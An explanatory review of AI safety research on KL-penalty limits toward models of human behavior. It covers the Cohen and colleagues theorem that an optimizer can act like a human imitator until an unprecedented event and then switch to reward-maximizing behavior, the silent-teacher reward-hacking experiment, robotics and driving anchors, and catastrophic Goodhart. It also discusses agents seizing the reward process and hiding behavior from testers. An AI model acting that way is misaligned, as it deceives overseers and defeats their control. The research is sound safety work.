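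A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration, for example by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else. An imitator could similarly ask a human for help, as in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), whose imitator takes the minimum over plausible models instead of their average. Making a model overconfident also reduces errors to some extent. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the rate of false statements. In an anchor, the same overconfidence would probably suppress useful new actions along with harmful ones.

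### Objections from practice

This Bayesian argument is connected to neural networks through their training loss, even though they don't keep a list of hypotheses or update a weight for each one. Li and Teng describe an earlier result by Grau-Moya and colleagues. If the training sequences come from many sources, each with its own frequency, a network that reaches the lowest possible average logarithmic loss makes the same predictions as a Bayes mixture with those frequencies as prior weights.

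Real networks only come close to that minimum, and Li and Teng calculate how much error the gap can cause. A gap of η bits adds an error of at most about η when averaged over all sources, but it can add as much as η/w for a single source with prior weight w. In their construction, the network predicts well until it receives an opening sequence to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability. If that probability is one in a million, a total gap of 0.01 bits is enough for the network to guess the next 10,000 binary symbols at random.

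A real imitator may therefore differ most from the Bayesian ideal in rare situations, where it could give a harmful action less weight than the ideal does, or far more. This makes the exact Bayesian figures unreliable for neural networks, but it is no reason to expect the networks to be safer. It is less clear whether networks give more weight to short programs, as Solomonoff induction does. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that networks approximately do, but they don't assume he is right, and the results on calibration don't depend on it.

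Developers can give some actions exactly zero probability by discarding unlikely tokens, but this misses harmful plans made of individually likely steps, and it works worst in new situations. Suppose the cutoff is one in a thousand. If an action has been absent from 10,000 observations, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 1/10,002, and the cutoff removes it. After only ten observations, the rule gives 1/12, and the action remains. The cutoff also removes rare actions that people do take. The zeros constrain the optimized policy only if developers measure KL from the truncated model, and then the policy can never take those rare actions, however useful they are.

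More data also reduces the problem in familiar situations, but slowly. Under Laplace's rule, going from 10,000 observations to 10 million raises the KL divergence needed to make an absent action certain from 9.2 nats to 16.1. If half the prior weight is on the hypothesis that humans never take the action, it rises from 18.4 nats to 32.2, so data helps more when the hypotheses include a general rule against the action. In either case, more data doesn't reduce the weight on hypotheses that make an exception for an event that has not yet happened.

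A larger dataset also contains more rare items. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural distributions, a constant fraction of items appear exactly once, however large the dataset. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that once a model gives probability to statements not in its training data, enlarging the dataset is not enough to eliminate false statements. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it applies better to arbitrary facts than to rule-governed behavior.

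Choosing data carefully can help more than adding data. Li and Teng show that if developers devote a fixed share of training to a rare family of situations, the bound on the error in those situations depends on that share rather than on how rare they are. Developers could, for example, collect many demonstrations of people declining to disable monitoring under pressure, but they can do this only for situations they foresee. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

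## The theorem that optimization can exploit that weight

An open-minded imitator keeps some weight on programs that copy people until a new event happens and then do something simple. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimizer can use this weight to get nearly all the available reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small. Their bound does not depend on how the humans would have behaved.

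### The statement

In the theorem's setting, a history is a single sequence of alternating actions and observations. Trusted humans chose the early actions, and the agent chooses the rest. The imitator β is Solomonoff induction, a mixture of programs that predicts both actions and observations, so it also serves as the agent's model of the world. A reward function U gives the whole history, up to a fixed horizon, a score between 0 and 1.

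An event E is a set of histories, and it happens when the history so far belongs to the set. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the set of histories in which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. E is unprecedented if it has not happened before. Cohen and Hutter earlier used these definitions in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) to design an idealized agent that avoids causing unprecedented events up to a chosen complexity, including bad ones that nobody has defined for it.

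Let h be the history at the moment E first happens, and let U*(h) be the highest expected reward that any policy can get from there, according to the mixture's predictions. Pick any target v below U*(h), however close. By Theorem 1, some policy π has an expected reward above v and satisfies

KL(π||β) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v·β(h)) + d bits,

where the divergence runs from E to the horizon. K(U) and K(E) are the description lengths of the reward function and the event. The third term is the description length of a single number, the target multiplied by the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements, and it is the same for every reward function, event and horizon.

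The bound does not include the human policy τ or the number of steps remaining. If the reward function and the event both have short descriptions, an agent with a modest KL budget can get near-maximal reward for as long as it runs.

The 2024 version of the paper divides the right-hand side by log 2, which gives a bound that is true but about twice as high as the proof requires. For example, 30 bits is 20.8 nats, but dividing 30 by log 2 gives 43.3.

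### A twin for every program

The proof begins with a planner, a program that searches through policies until it finds one with an expected reward above v and then follows it. No program can compute these expected rewards exactly, because the calculation divides by β(h), which a program can only approximate from below. Multiplying the expected reward by β(h) removes the division, so the planner can improve its estimate of the product until the estimate exceeds v·β(h). The planner takes v·β(h) as an input, so the bound includes that number's description length. The search always ends because v is below the best achievable reward.

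Any program s in the mixture has a twin that runs s until E happens and the planner from then on. The twin consists of s, the planner, a test for E and some code to join them, so it is at most Δ bits longer than s, where Δ is the sum of the four terms in the bound. The mixture contains every program, so it contains the twin. Each extra bit halves a program's prior weight, so the twin has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of s.

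Data from before E cannot change the ratio of the two programs' weights, so the twin still has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s when E occurs. The same is true of every program in the mixture and its twin. Since the weights of all the programs sum to one, the twins together have at least 2^−Δ of the total.

After E, all the twins follow the planner's policy π. The probability that the mixture gives to any later sequence of actions a is therefore at least the twins' share of the weight times π's probability:

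β(a) ≥ 2^−Δ · π(a).

This is true whatever the agent observes. The ratio π(a)/β(a) never exceeds 2^Δ, so its base-2 logarithm never exceeds Δ. KL divergence in bits is the average of that logarithm under π, so it can't exceed Δ either.

The Bayesian guarantee for human behavior uses the same inequality, with the true human policy in place of the twins. The proof limits the ratio for every individual sequence of actions, which is stronger than a limit on KL because KL is only an average.

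The argument also applies to policies that don't maximize reward. If a program of c bits can compute a policy, switching to that policy after E increases the KL divergence by at most K(E) + c bits plus a constant. This bound depends on how simple the new behavior is, so it is the same for harmful and harmless policies whose programs have the same length.

### Thirty bits

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward function takes 5 bits to describe, the event 10 bits, the target number 10 bits, and the code that joins them 5 bits. Then Δ is 30 bits, or 20.8 nats, which averages 0.0002 nats per token over 100,000 tokens.

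Almost all of the divergence comes at the start. Suppose the twins begin with 2^−30 of the weight, about one part in a billion, and all the other programs give each of the planner's actions a probability of 1%. After five such actions, the twins have 90% of the weight and the divergence has reached 29.85 bits. All the policy's later actions together add at most 0.15 bits, however many there are.

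The later steps add so little to the KL divergence because the imitator conditions on the whole history, which now includes the agent's own actions, and treats those actions as evidence about what the demonstrators do. If developers froze the weights at their values from the human data, each of these actions would add about 6.6 bits, however many came before it. But the imitator then couldn't use recent history to infer which kind of person or task it was imitating.

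A policy with a budget smaller than Δ can still make the switch some of the time. With 10 nats, it can switch in about half the cases where E happens, just as it could raise the probability of any other one-in-a-billion event to about one half.

A fixed penalty protects less the longer the task lasts. Suppose switching raises the reward by 0.4 per step over 100,000 steps. The total gain is 40,000, while the divergence is still at most 20.8 nats, so the penalty weight λ would have to exceed about 1,900 for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

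### Imitating until the event

Theorem 1 covers only what happens after E, but the budget usually applies from the moment the agent starts. Cohen and colleagues connect the two with a simple strategy. The agent copies the imitator exactly until an unprecedented event occurs, then switches to the planner's policy. Copying uses none of the budget, so all of it remains when E occurs.

The strategy works only if the agent loses little reward by waiting. An agent with an hour to finish a job can't wait a year for something new to happen, but one that collects rewards over a decade would lose a small share of them by doing so. Until the new event happens, the agent behaves identically to the imitator, so testers who examine it only in familiar circumstances would find no difference.

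An agent could also cause an unprecedented event through its own actions. If the imitator gives one such action a 1% chance, taking it uses 6.6 bits of the KL budget.

The event can also be one that has happened before. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) measures the novelty of a moment by its stopping complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. A program that halts the nth time E happens is only about log₂ n + 2·log₂ log₂ n bits longer than one that halts the first time. Picking out the hundredth occurrence of E therefore takes about 12 more bits than picking out the first, and a twin that switches at the hundredth occurrence has a correspondingly smaller share of the weight.

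Short programs can pick out only a limited number of moments, though. Each program halts at most once in a given history, so at most 2^b moments can have a stopping complexity of b bits or less. For 10 bits, the limit is about a thousand moments, however long the history is.

### Why more data hardly raises the limit

A larger dataset would make any given KL budget safer if simple new events ran out as data accumulated. Cohen and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that they run out extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

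The only event the proof needs is "it is now step T", which happens once, is always new when it happens, and takes about as many bits to describe as T itself does. The proof then depends on how simple a number larger than t can be, for which Cohen and colleagues use a 1970 theorem from Zvonkin and Levin's *The Complexity of Finite Objects*. For any computable function f that rises to infinity, however slowly, the simplest number above t eventually has a description shorter than f(t).

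A short argument shows why, at least when f never decreases. Let n be the next whole number that f will reach. The step at which f reaches n is still in the future, and "the first step at which f reaches n" describes it completely. The definition of f has a fixed length, so this description takes only about log₂ n bits plus a constant. The current value of f is at least n − 1, which is far more than that for large n.

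For example, after a million steps, the next power of two is 2²⁰, whose exponent takes about 8.6 bits in the code that Ebtekar and Cohen use for whole numbers. After a trillion steps, the next power is 2⁴⁰, whose exponent takes about 10.2 bits. A millionfold increase in data therefore raises this part of the bound by 1.6 bits, or 1.1 nats. By comparison, under Laplace's rule, a thousandfold increase adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence needed to make an absent action certain.

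Proposition 2 assumes an unlimited future, which makes it less worrying for a system that runs only briefly. After a trillion steps, 2⁴⁰ is still about 100 billion steps away, so an agent that runs for only a million steps cannot reach it. The agent has to choose from the numbers in its own stretch of the sequence, and the simplest of these typically takes about log₂(10¹²/10⁶) ≈ 20 bits. Each doubling of the training data adds about one bit for such an agent. This is more than Proposition 2 alone suggests, but it is still only 13.8 nats.

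Events other than clock readings can also separate everything in the training data from everything afterward, such as a new calendar year, a change of government or the release of a new tool. A system may encounter several of these in its first week of use.

### From high reward to danger

Theorem 1 is about reward and contains no notion of harm. Concluding that a KL-limited agent would be dangerous takes several more premises, besides a budget large enough for the switch:

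- Policies with near-maximal reward are unsafe.
- The optimizer finds such a policy.
- The agent can still predict its rewards after an unprecedented event.
- Simple new events keep arising while the agent runs.

Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that near-maximal reward is dangerous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that when resources are limited, maximizing a function of only some of the things people care about can be arbitrarily bad for the rest. Turner and colleagues found in 2021 that optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that an agent can make its long-term reward nearly certain only by controlling everything that might threaten it, including people.

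These arguments are much stronger for an agent that acts in the world over a long period than for one with a narrow task. A model that solves a mathematics problem correctly gets the maximum reward, so it gains nothing by seizing control of the grader. The danger depends on how much more reward the best policy overall earns than the best safe policy. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.95 and taking over the reward process earns 0.9999. Then every policy that earns more than 0.95 is unsafe, and by the theorem a budget of Δ is enough to reach one. If honest work can also earn 0.9999, the policy that the theorem guarantees may be harmless. Cohen and colleagues call it "fairly plausible" that only unsafe strategies secure near-maximal reward permanently, which seems right for an open-ended agent that could tamper with the channel that delivers its reward.

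An existence proof doesn't describe what training finds, but it does constrain the optimum. If one policy within the KL budget earns more than v, the best policy within that budget does too. So if every policy that earns more than v is unsafe, an ideal optimizer under that budget will choose an unsafe one, even if it isn't the policy in the proof. Cohen and colleagues also show that some programs approach this constrained optimum as they get more computing time.

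Real training is a long way from that ideal. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that the system has already tried, and in the 30-bit example, sampling from the twins' share of the imitator would produce the switch about once in every billion times that E happened. If training ends before E, the system also gets no direct feedback on what to do afterward. To make the switch, it would have to plan for it or carry over a habit learned elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current systems were too weak to show this failure precisely, although they had seen a language model amplify simple behavior that people would not show. Better planners would come closer to the ideal, so the objection is less reassuring about future systems than about those Cohen and colleagues tested.

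In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier misreads them. An attacker searches for the most damaging change that keeps the image close to the original, much as an optimizer searches for the highest reward while staying close to the base model. The comparison gives some support to the idea that optimizers can find damaging changes within such limits, though someone attacking a classifier usually gets immediate feedback on every attempt.

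Another reader questioned whether the agent would know how to get reward after an unprecedented event. If the agent can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, the reader argued, the imitator can probably extrapolate normal behavior there too. A third reader replied that reward generalizes further than behavior. People can recognize a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even when it was reached by steps they would never have taken. This reply is persuasive for goals that are easy to recognize, and the sum of the numbers arriving through a reward channel is about as easy to recognize as a goal can be.

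After E, however, the mixture's predictions are uncertain about the world as well as about how people will act. Some of its programs predict that rewards will collapse once E happens, but when rewards lie between 0 and 1, these programs have too little weight to lower the expected reward much. Ebtekar and Cohen change this by letting the agent's world model include an enormous loss, −L, that never actually occurs. After a simple new event, even a small chance of that loss lowers the expected reward so much that the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. The required L roughly doubles with each extra bit in the description of E. An optimizer's confidence after a new event therefore depends on which possible losses its designers include in its world model.

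The premise that simple new events keep arising is the best supported of the four, given Proposition 2 and the ordinary pace of change in the world. But Cohen and colleagues analyze a single unbroken lifetime, whereas a chatbot starts afresh in every conversation, which leaves little time for a new event to occur. If the conversation takes place after the training data end, though, the new event may already have happened before the first message.

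### Solomonoff induction and real imitators

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so the theorem does not apply directly to any imitator that developers could build. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider a series of computable approximations that approach the ideal mixture. As the approximation and the optimizer both improve, the constraint weakens toward the limit in Theorem 1. This does not prove anything definite about any particular approximation, but it suggests that making an imitator closer to Bayesian would not remove the problem.

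The proof uses only two properties of the mixture. For every program, the mixture also contains a version with an exception added, and adding the exception reduces the program's weight by a bounded factor that doesn't depend on earlier data. A computable learner with both properties has the same weakness, provided its hypotheses can run long enough to carry out the planning. Laplace's rule lacks the first property, so under that rule more data steadily reduces the weight on actions absent from the data.

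Whether neural networks have these properties is an empirical question. Ebtekar and Cohen point to three studies from 2024 and 2025 which suggest that deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction. But the proof requires more than a general preference for simple functions. A network could favor simple explanations of its data and still assign no measurable weight to "behave like a person until E, then approve every request".

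The complexity terms may also be large. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, and even a compact planner would probably take hundreds or thousands of bits in any familiar programming language. At 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats. That is 0.69 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer, which is enough for developers to notice, but only 0.0007 nats per token over a million tokens of work by an agent. The theorem therefore matters far more for long-running agents than for chatbots that give short answers, at least if the budget grows with the length of the task.

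K(U) depends on how the reward reaches the agent. If rewards arrive as numbers among the observations, a very short program can add them up. In ordinary RLHF, the reward comes from a separate neural network, often with billions of parameters, and the policy typically never sees the scores. Describing that network would take a very large number of bits. But if some simple behavior happens to score well, the policy does not need a description of the reward function, because the bound for switching to a fixed behavior depends only on the length of that behavior's program.

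For an event like an email to the White House, K(E) probably overstates the extra program length needed, because it includes the bits required to define email, government and much else from scratch. Any program that predicts people well must already represent the things people write about. Its twin could reuse that code and add only enough to identify the event.

Cohen and colleagues find K(v·β(h)) the hardest term to interpret, and note that any simple pattern in how well the base policy has predicted events would reduce it. As a rough limit, if the mixture gave the history a probability of about one in 2^1,000,000, describing that probability's order of magnitude takes about 29 bits, and getting within 1% of the best achievable reward takes about 7 more. For a history with a probability of one in 2^1,000,000,000,000, the total rises from about 36 bits to 58. This term can therefore grow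 with the amount of data too, though only logarithmically.

A different planner avoids the term by searching for a fixed number of steps, rather than until it passes a target, and then following the best policy it has found. A limit of 2^100 steps takes only about 12 bits to describe. If some agent could find a near-optimal policy in practice, a planner with that much computation should be able to find one too.

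These calculations all concern Δ, an upper limit on the divergence that the switch requires. The imitator may give simple behavior after E far more weight than the twins alone account for, and the switch would then require less divergence than Δ. Even a developer who could compute Δ and set the budget just below it would therefore have no guarantee of safety.

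## Experiments on optimizers exploiting a flawed model of human behavior

Because nobody can run Solomonoff induction, Cohen and colleagues tested their argument on a neural network, the base version of Mistral's language model Mixtral 8x7B, which had only learned to predict text. They wanted to know whether an optimizer whose KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats would still find simple behavior that people rarely show.

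### A teacher rewarded for cheerful students

The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, writing one token at a time. Mixtral writes the student's lines and is also the base policy for the teacher's lines. Each time the student finishes a reply, a small sentiment classifier called DistilBERT scores how positive it sounds, from 0 to 1, and that score is the agent's reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

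A cheerful student is a plausible sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations, but few people would want a teacher to maximize cheerfulness regardless of the consequences.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token and couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the agent never learned to earn much reward.

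They therefore built a policy that works within a KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network outputs a proposed distribution and the share of the remaining budget to use. The program blends the proposal with Mixtral's distribution until the divergence from Mixtral equals that share, or uses the proposal unblended if its divergence is already smaller. After the agent picks a token, the program subtracts the token's log-ratio, ln(π/β), from the budget.

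Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of what successful optimization does, but so few runs provide little evidence about how often optimization succeeds.

### What the agents learned

The agents learned to leave their lines empty. When the teacher's line is empty, the student often replies with an empty line too, and DistilBERT scores an empty reply as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5.

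Silence raises the agent's total reward because the total is a sum over replies, and silent exchanges are short enough to fit more replies into an episode. If an ordinary exchange takes 32 tokens and a silent one takes 8, an episode has room for 8 ordinary exchanges, worth at most 8 points, or 32 silent ones, worth 16. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line breaks to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agents' KL budget was too small for that switch, and they couldn't guarantee silence, but they used almost all of the budget to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

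Much of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Mixtral predicts that a teacher will speak, so it gives an empty line a low probability at first. After several silent exchanges it predicts more silence, so continuing the pattern adds very little divergence. The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 also accumulates most of its divergence when it switches to simple behavior.

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts and choose the one with the better teacher and the one with the more complex or unpredictable teacher. It preferred the base model to the optimized agents by a wide margin:

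| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agents and base model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agents and base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 20-nat agents and 10-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, which implies about 300 comparisons behind each figure.

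The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens, kept the total KL budgets the same and trained the agents further. For the 20-nat agents, this lowered the average budget from 0.08 nats per token to 0.04. Empty replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents, even though spreading the same budget over more text might be expected to make the transcripts look more normal. Staying silent uses most of its share of the budget at the start, so a longer episode gives the agent more time to benefit from it.

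Researchers still often state KL limits per token. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a main budget of about 0.3 nats per token, the point at which its models' helpfulness began to drop consistently. The budget represents how far later fine-tuning moves a model and is not a safety limit. Over 256 tokens, this budget comes to about 77 nats, almost four times the larger budget in the teacher experiment.

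### How unusual is a silent teacher?

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents diverge more from real conversations than from Mixtral. An agent limited to a KL divergence of 10 nats from a base policy can make a behavior certain only if the base policy gives it a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents diverge from the real data by more than 10 nats, even though they stay within 10 nats of Mixtral.

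This is an educated guess about the data, and it assumes that the agent goes silent in nearly every episode. If it went silent in only half of them, the two-coin formula would guarantee a divergence above 10 nats only if fewer than about one in two billion real conversations went this way.

Mixtral also learned from many kinds of documents, possibly including worksheets and script templates with nothing after the speakers' names. If such documents are common enough, Mixtral may be predicting its training data accurately, and the mistake would be to treat that data as a record of how teachers behave.

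### How much the experiment supports the theory

The experiment supports one central part of the argument, that an optimizer can steer an imitator into simple, unusual behavior while keeping the KL divergence small. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple and probably close to optimal here, but only because this reward happens to favor a very simple behavior. Unlike the policy in the theorem, which can wait for an unprecedented event, the agents began to move toward silence within the first few replies.

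Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian predictor, though its training minimized logarithmic loss, which is the right objective from a Bayesian point of view. The experiment also used only one task, one base model, and one judge, GPT-3.5. A stronger judge would probably agree that a silent teacher is worse, but it might give different percentages. The behavior was bad but not dangerous. Cohen and colleagues say a student would probably find it condescending.

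A further limitation is that Mixtral both predicted the teacher's behavior and played the student. The agent's strategy works only if the student keeps accepting silence, and a real student would probably ask what was wrong or leave. Mixtral's predictions kept the KL penalty for the teacher's silence small, and they also let silence earn reward because the simulated student went along with it. Using people or a different model as the student would help to separate the two effects.

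### Excess weight and false confidence

A KL penalty toward a model of human behavior can fail in two opposite ways. If the model gives too much probability to actions that people avoid, the penalty does too little to discourage them. If the model, without good reason, gives nearly all its probability to one action in a situation unlike its data, the penalty pulls the optimized policy toward that action even if it is a poor one.

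The silent teacher exploited the excess probability that the model of human behavior gave to silence. False confidence in imitation models is a familiar problem in robotics. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) traced it to how these models estimate their own uncertainty in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*.

A robot's actions are usually continuous, such as how far to move each joint, so its policy often uses a normal distribution for each one. If the optimized policy and the anchor have the same variance σ² and their means differ by m, the KL divergence is m²/(2σ²). If m is 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 5 nats when it is 0.001. An anchor whose variance is too small therefore penalizes even small departures heavily.

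Rudner and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door. The network's variance was appropriately small along the demonstrated paths, but it fell to almost zero away from them, where the network had no data and should have been least certain. Ordinary imitation training rewards a good fit to the demonstrations and does nothing to keep the network uncertain elsewhere.

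To isolate the effect of the anchor's variance, the researchers trained simulated walking robots with anchors that differed only in variance. Each anchor's average actions earned 60% of the best possible performance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL penalty and the training updates grew enormously, and learning slowed or collapsed. At still smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

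To solve this problem, the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. They compared it with neural-network estimates of uncertainty on the door task. Every anchor had the same average actions, which by themselves opened the door about 80% of the time. Policies trained with the neural-network estimates succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse, while success with the Gaussian process reached nearly 100%. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 for the neural networks didn't help enough, because the anchor needs to be much less certain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

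### The conflict between the two repairs

The natural way to fix false confidence is to make the anchor more uncertain in states unlike its data. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt et al., 2026) does this with a network whose distribution over actions becomes nearly uniform in unfamiliar states. The paper tests it on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, such as stacking blocks and making coffee. This network clearly helped in six of them. Removing the KL penalty caused the robot to permanently lose what it had learned from the demonstrations in six tasks.

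A uniform anchor, however, gives every action the same probability, so it penalizes a harmful action as much as an equally precise harmless one. This is acceptable when a robot is learning to pick up a mug and the reward correctly records whether it succeeded. When the reward is flawed, designers need guidance from human behavior most in unfamiliar states, where a uniform anchor provides none.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) shows that standard imitation can also give no probability to actions the demonstrator takes, so later reinforcement learning can't discover that they work. Mixing in random actions solves this, but it can require many more attempts and gives weight to actions no demonstrator would take.

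Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, instead vary how strongly the robot imitates. Several networks estimate how much reward the demonstrated action and the robot's own action would bring. The higher the estimated probability that the demonstrated action is better, the more strongly the robot copies it. On a block-stacking task, this method succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 6% for an earlier method that either copied or ignored each demonstration. But the method depends on a correct reward, because an agent with a flawed one would stop imitating people whenever an exploit looked more rewarding than what they did.

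The robotics experiments show that learning depends heavily on how good the anchor's uncertainty estimates are. They provide little evidence about safety under a flawed reward, because the manipulation tasks reward success itself and leave the optimizer little to exploit.

### Driving

A study of driving gives some of the best evidence for human anchors. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars in traffic made up of copies of the same policy. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Cars trained on this reward alone drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. The researchers then added a penalty for departing from a small model trained on as little as 30 minutes of human driving.

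They tested the cars in 10,000 new scenes where the other vehicles followed recorded human routes. With an anchor trained on three hours of driving, the share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. Collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour fell from about 50 to about one. But the share of scenes where the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.2%.

Here the anchor added courteous driving habits that the reward left out, such as keeping a safe distance and yielding at intersections. The trained cars also drove much better than the anchor, so a rough model of human behavior was enough. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unclear how much the result depends on the anchor's quality.

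The study's penalty uses the reversed divergence, KL(β||π), which barely restricts rare actions. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether a limit on KL(π||β) prevents rare harmful acts. *SPACeR* (2025) trains simulated cars with KL(π||β), using a larger model of human driving as β, but like the earlier study, its aim is realistic everyday driving.

### Reward hacking in language models

Recent experiments with language models have produced conflicting results on whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to get high scores from a language model that graded its answers without reasoning first. The researchers tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and also no penalty. Scores from a stronger judge showed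 similar reward hacking in every case. The paper notes that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton also found no measurable benefit from the penalty in 2023.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found the opposite. Without its KL penalty, models hacked the reward in 42% to 55% of cases by a strict measure. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.7%, even at a weight of 0.01, except under a prompt called "Pro-hack", where it was 7.6% at the lowest weight. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

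The formula for the optimal policy, π ∝ β·exp(U/λ), suggests one reason why such results could differ. If a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, which is more likely when a program checks the answers, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the base model. Even a small penalty weight then keeps a rare hack rare, as long as the model can find honest solutions. If misleading answers score higher than honest ones, which is more likely with a fallible judge, the optimal policy shifts probability toward the misleading answers, and a small weight does little to stop it. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

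A KL penalty can preserve a base model's bad behavior even when the reward is correct. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the base model sometimes produces bad outputs, the optimal policy under a KL penalty does too. Lowering their probability further would worsen the score on the penalized objective.

None of these later experiments repeats the teacher study's main test, which gave an optimizer a fixed total budget and looked for behavior that the base model allows but people would almost never show.

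### The comparison with adversarial examples

The comparison between KL-limited optimizers and attacks on image classifiers fits some of these results better than others. The models that learned to get high scores from a weak judge resemble an attacker who searches for inputs that a classifier misclassifies. The silent teacher doesn't, because DistilBERT correctly classified an empty reply as neutral. The flaw was in adding up the scores, which rewarded the agent for fitting in as many replies as possible.

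An attacker's changes to an image are often too small for a person to notice. A KL budget of 10 nats, however, is enough for an optimizer to make large, obvious changes in behavior, so its exploits are easier to spot for anyone who reads the transcript.

Checking images at several scales can make classifiers harder to fool, and a similar idea for text is to apply the KL penalty to summaries as well as to individual tokens. If the same procedure summarizes the agent's transcripts and Mixtral's, the divergence between the summaries can't exceed the 10 or 20 nats already allowed, because giving many texts the same summary cannot increase the KL divergence. A summary of the silent lesson would certainly look odd, but the check would add protection only with a separate model of human behavior that gives silent teachers less weight than Mixtral does.

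## Heavy-tailed reward error

The silent teacher exploited a flaw in the imitator, which probably made silence more likely than it is in real conversations. A KL limit can also fail when the imitator is perfect, meaning that the base policy β equals the human policy τ. People very occasionally do something that the reward function scores far too highly. If such scores are extreme enough, an optimizer can gain enormous reward by making those actions slightly more common, which hardly changes the KL divergence.

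*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this is possible. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In catastrophic Goodhart, the proxy reward grows without limit while true utility stays no higher than the base policy's.

### Heavy and light tails

When the base policy acts, its proxy reward U = V + X varies from one episode to the next, and so do the true utility V and the error X. The upper tail of a distribution is the probability of a value above t, for large t. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every s > 0,

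e^(st) · P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞.

Any other distribution is light-tailed, including that of any quantity with an upper limit. The normal distribution is also light-tailed. A value more than 5 standard deviations above the mean is about 110 times rarer than one more than 4 above it, and a value more than 6 above is another 290 times rarer. If P(X > t) = t⁻³, by contrast, doubling t makes the probability eight times smaller, however large t is.

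A language model with a limit on text length can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards always have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues still call these rewards effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over that range.

### A large gain for little divergence

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any target M and any ε > 0, some other distribution of rewards has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the base policy's reward distribution below ε.

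The proof constructs this distribution from a threshold t and a constant c smaller than t. It raises the total probability of outcomes that score above t to c/t and scales down the rest to compensate, keeping relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The outcomes above t then contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the mean. The divergence follows from the two-coin formula, with p = c/t and q as the original probability of a score above t.

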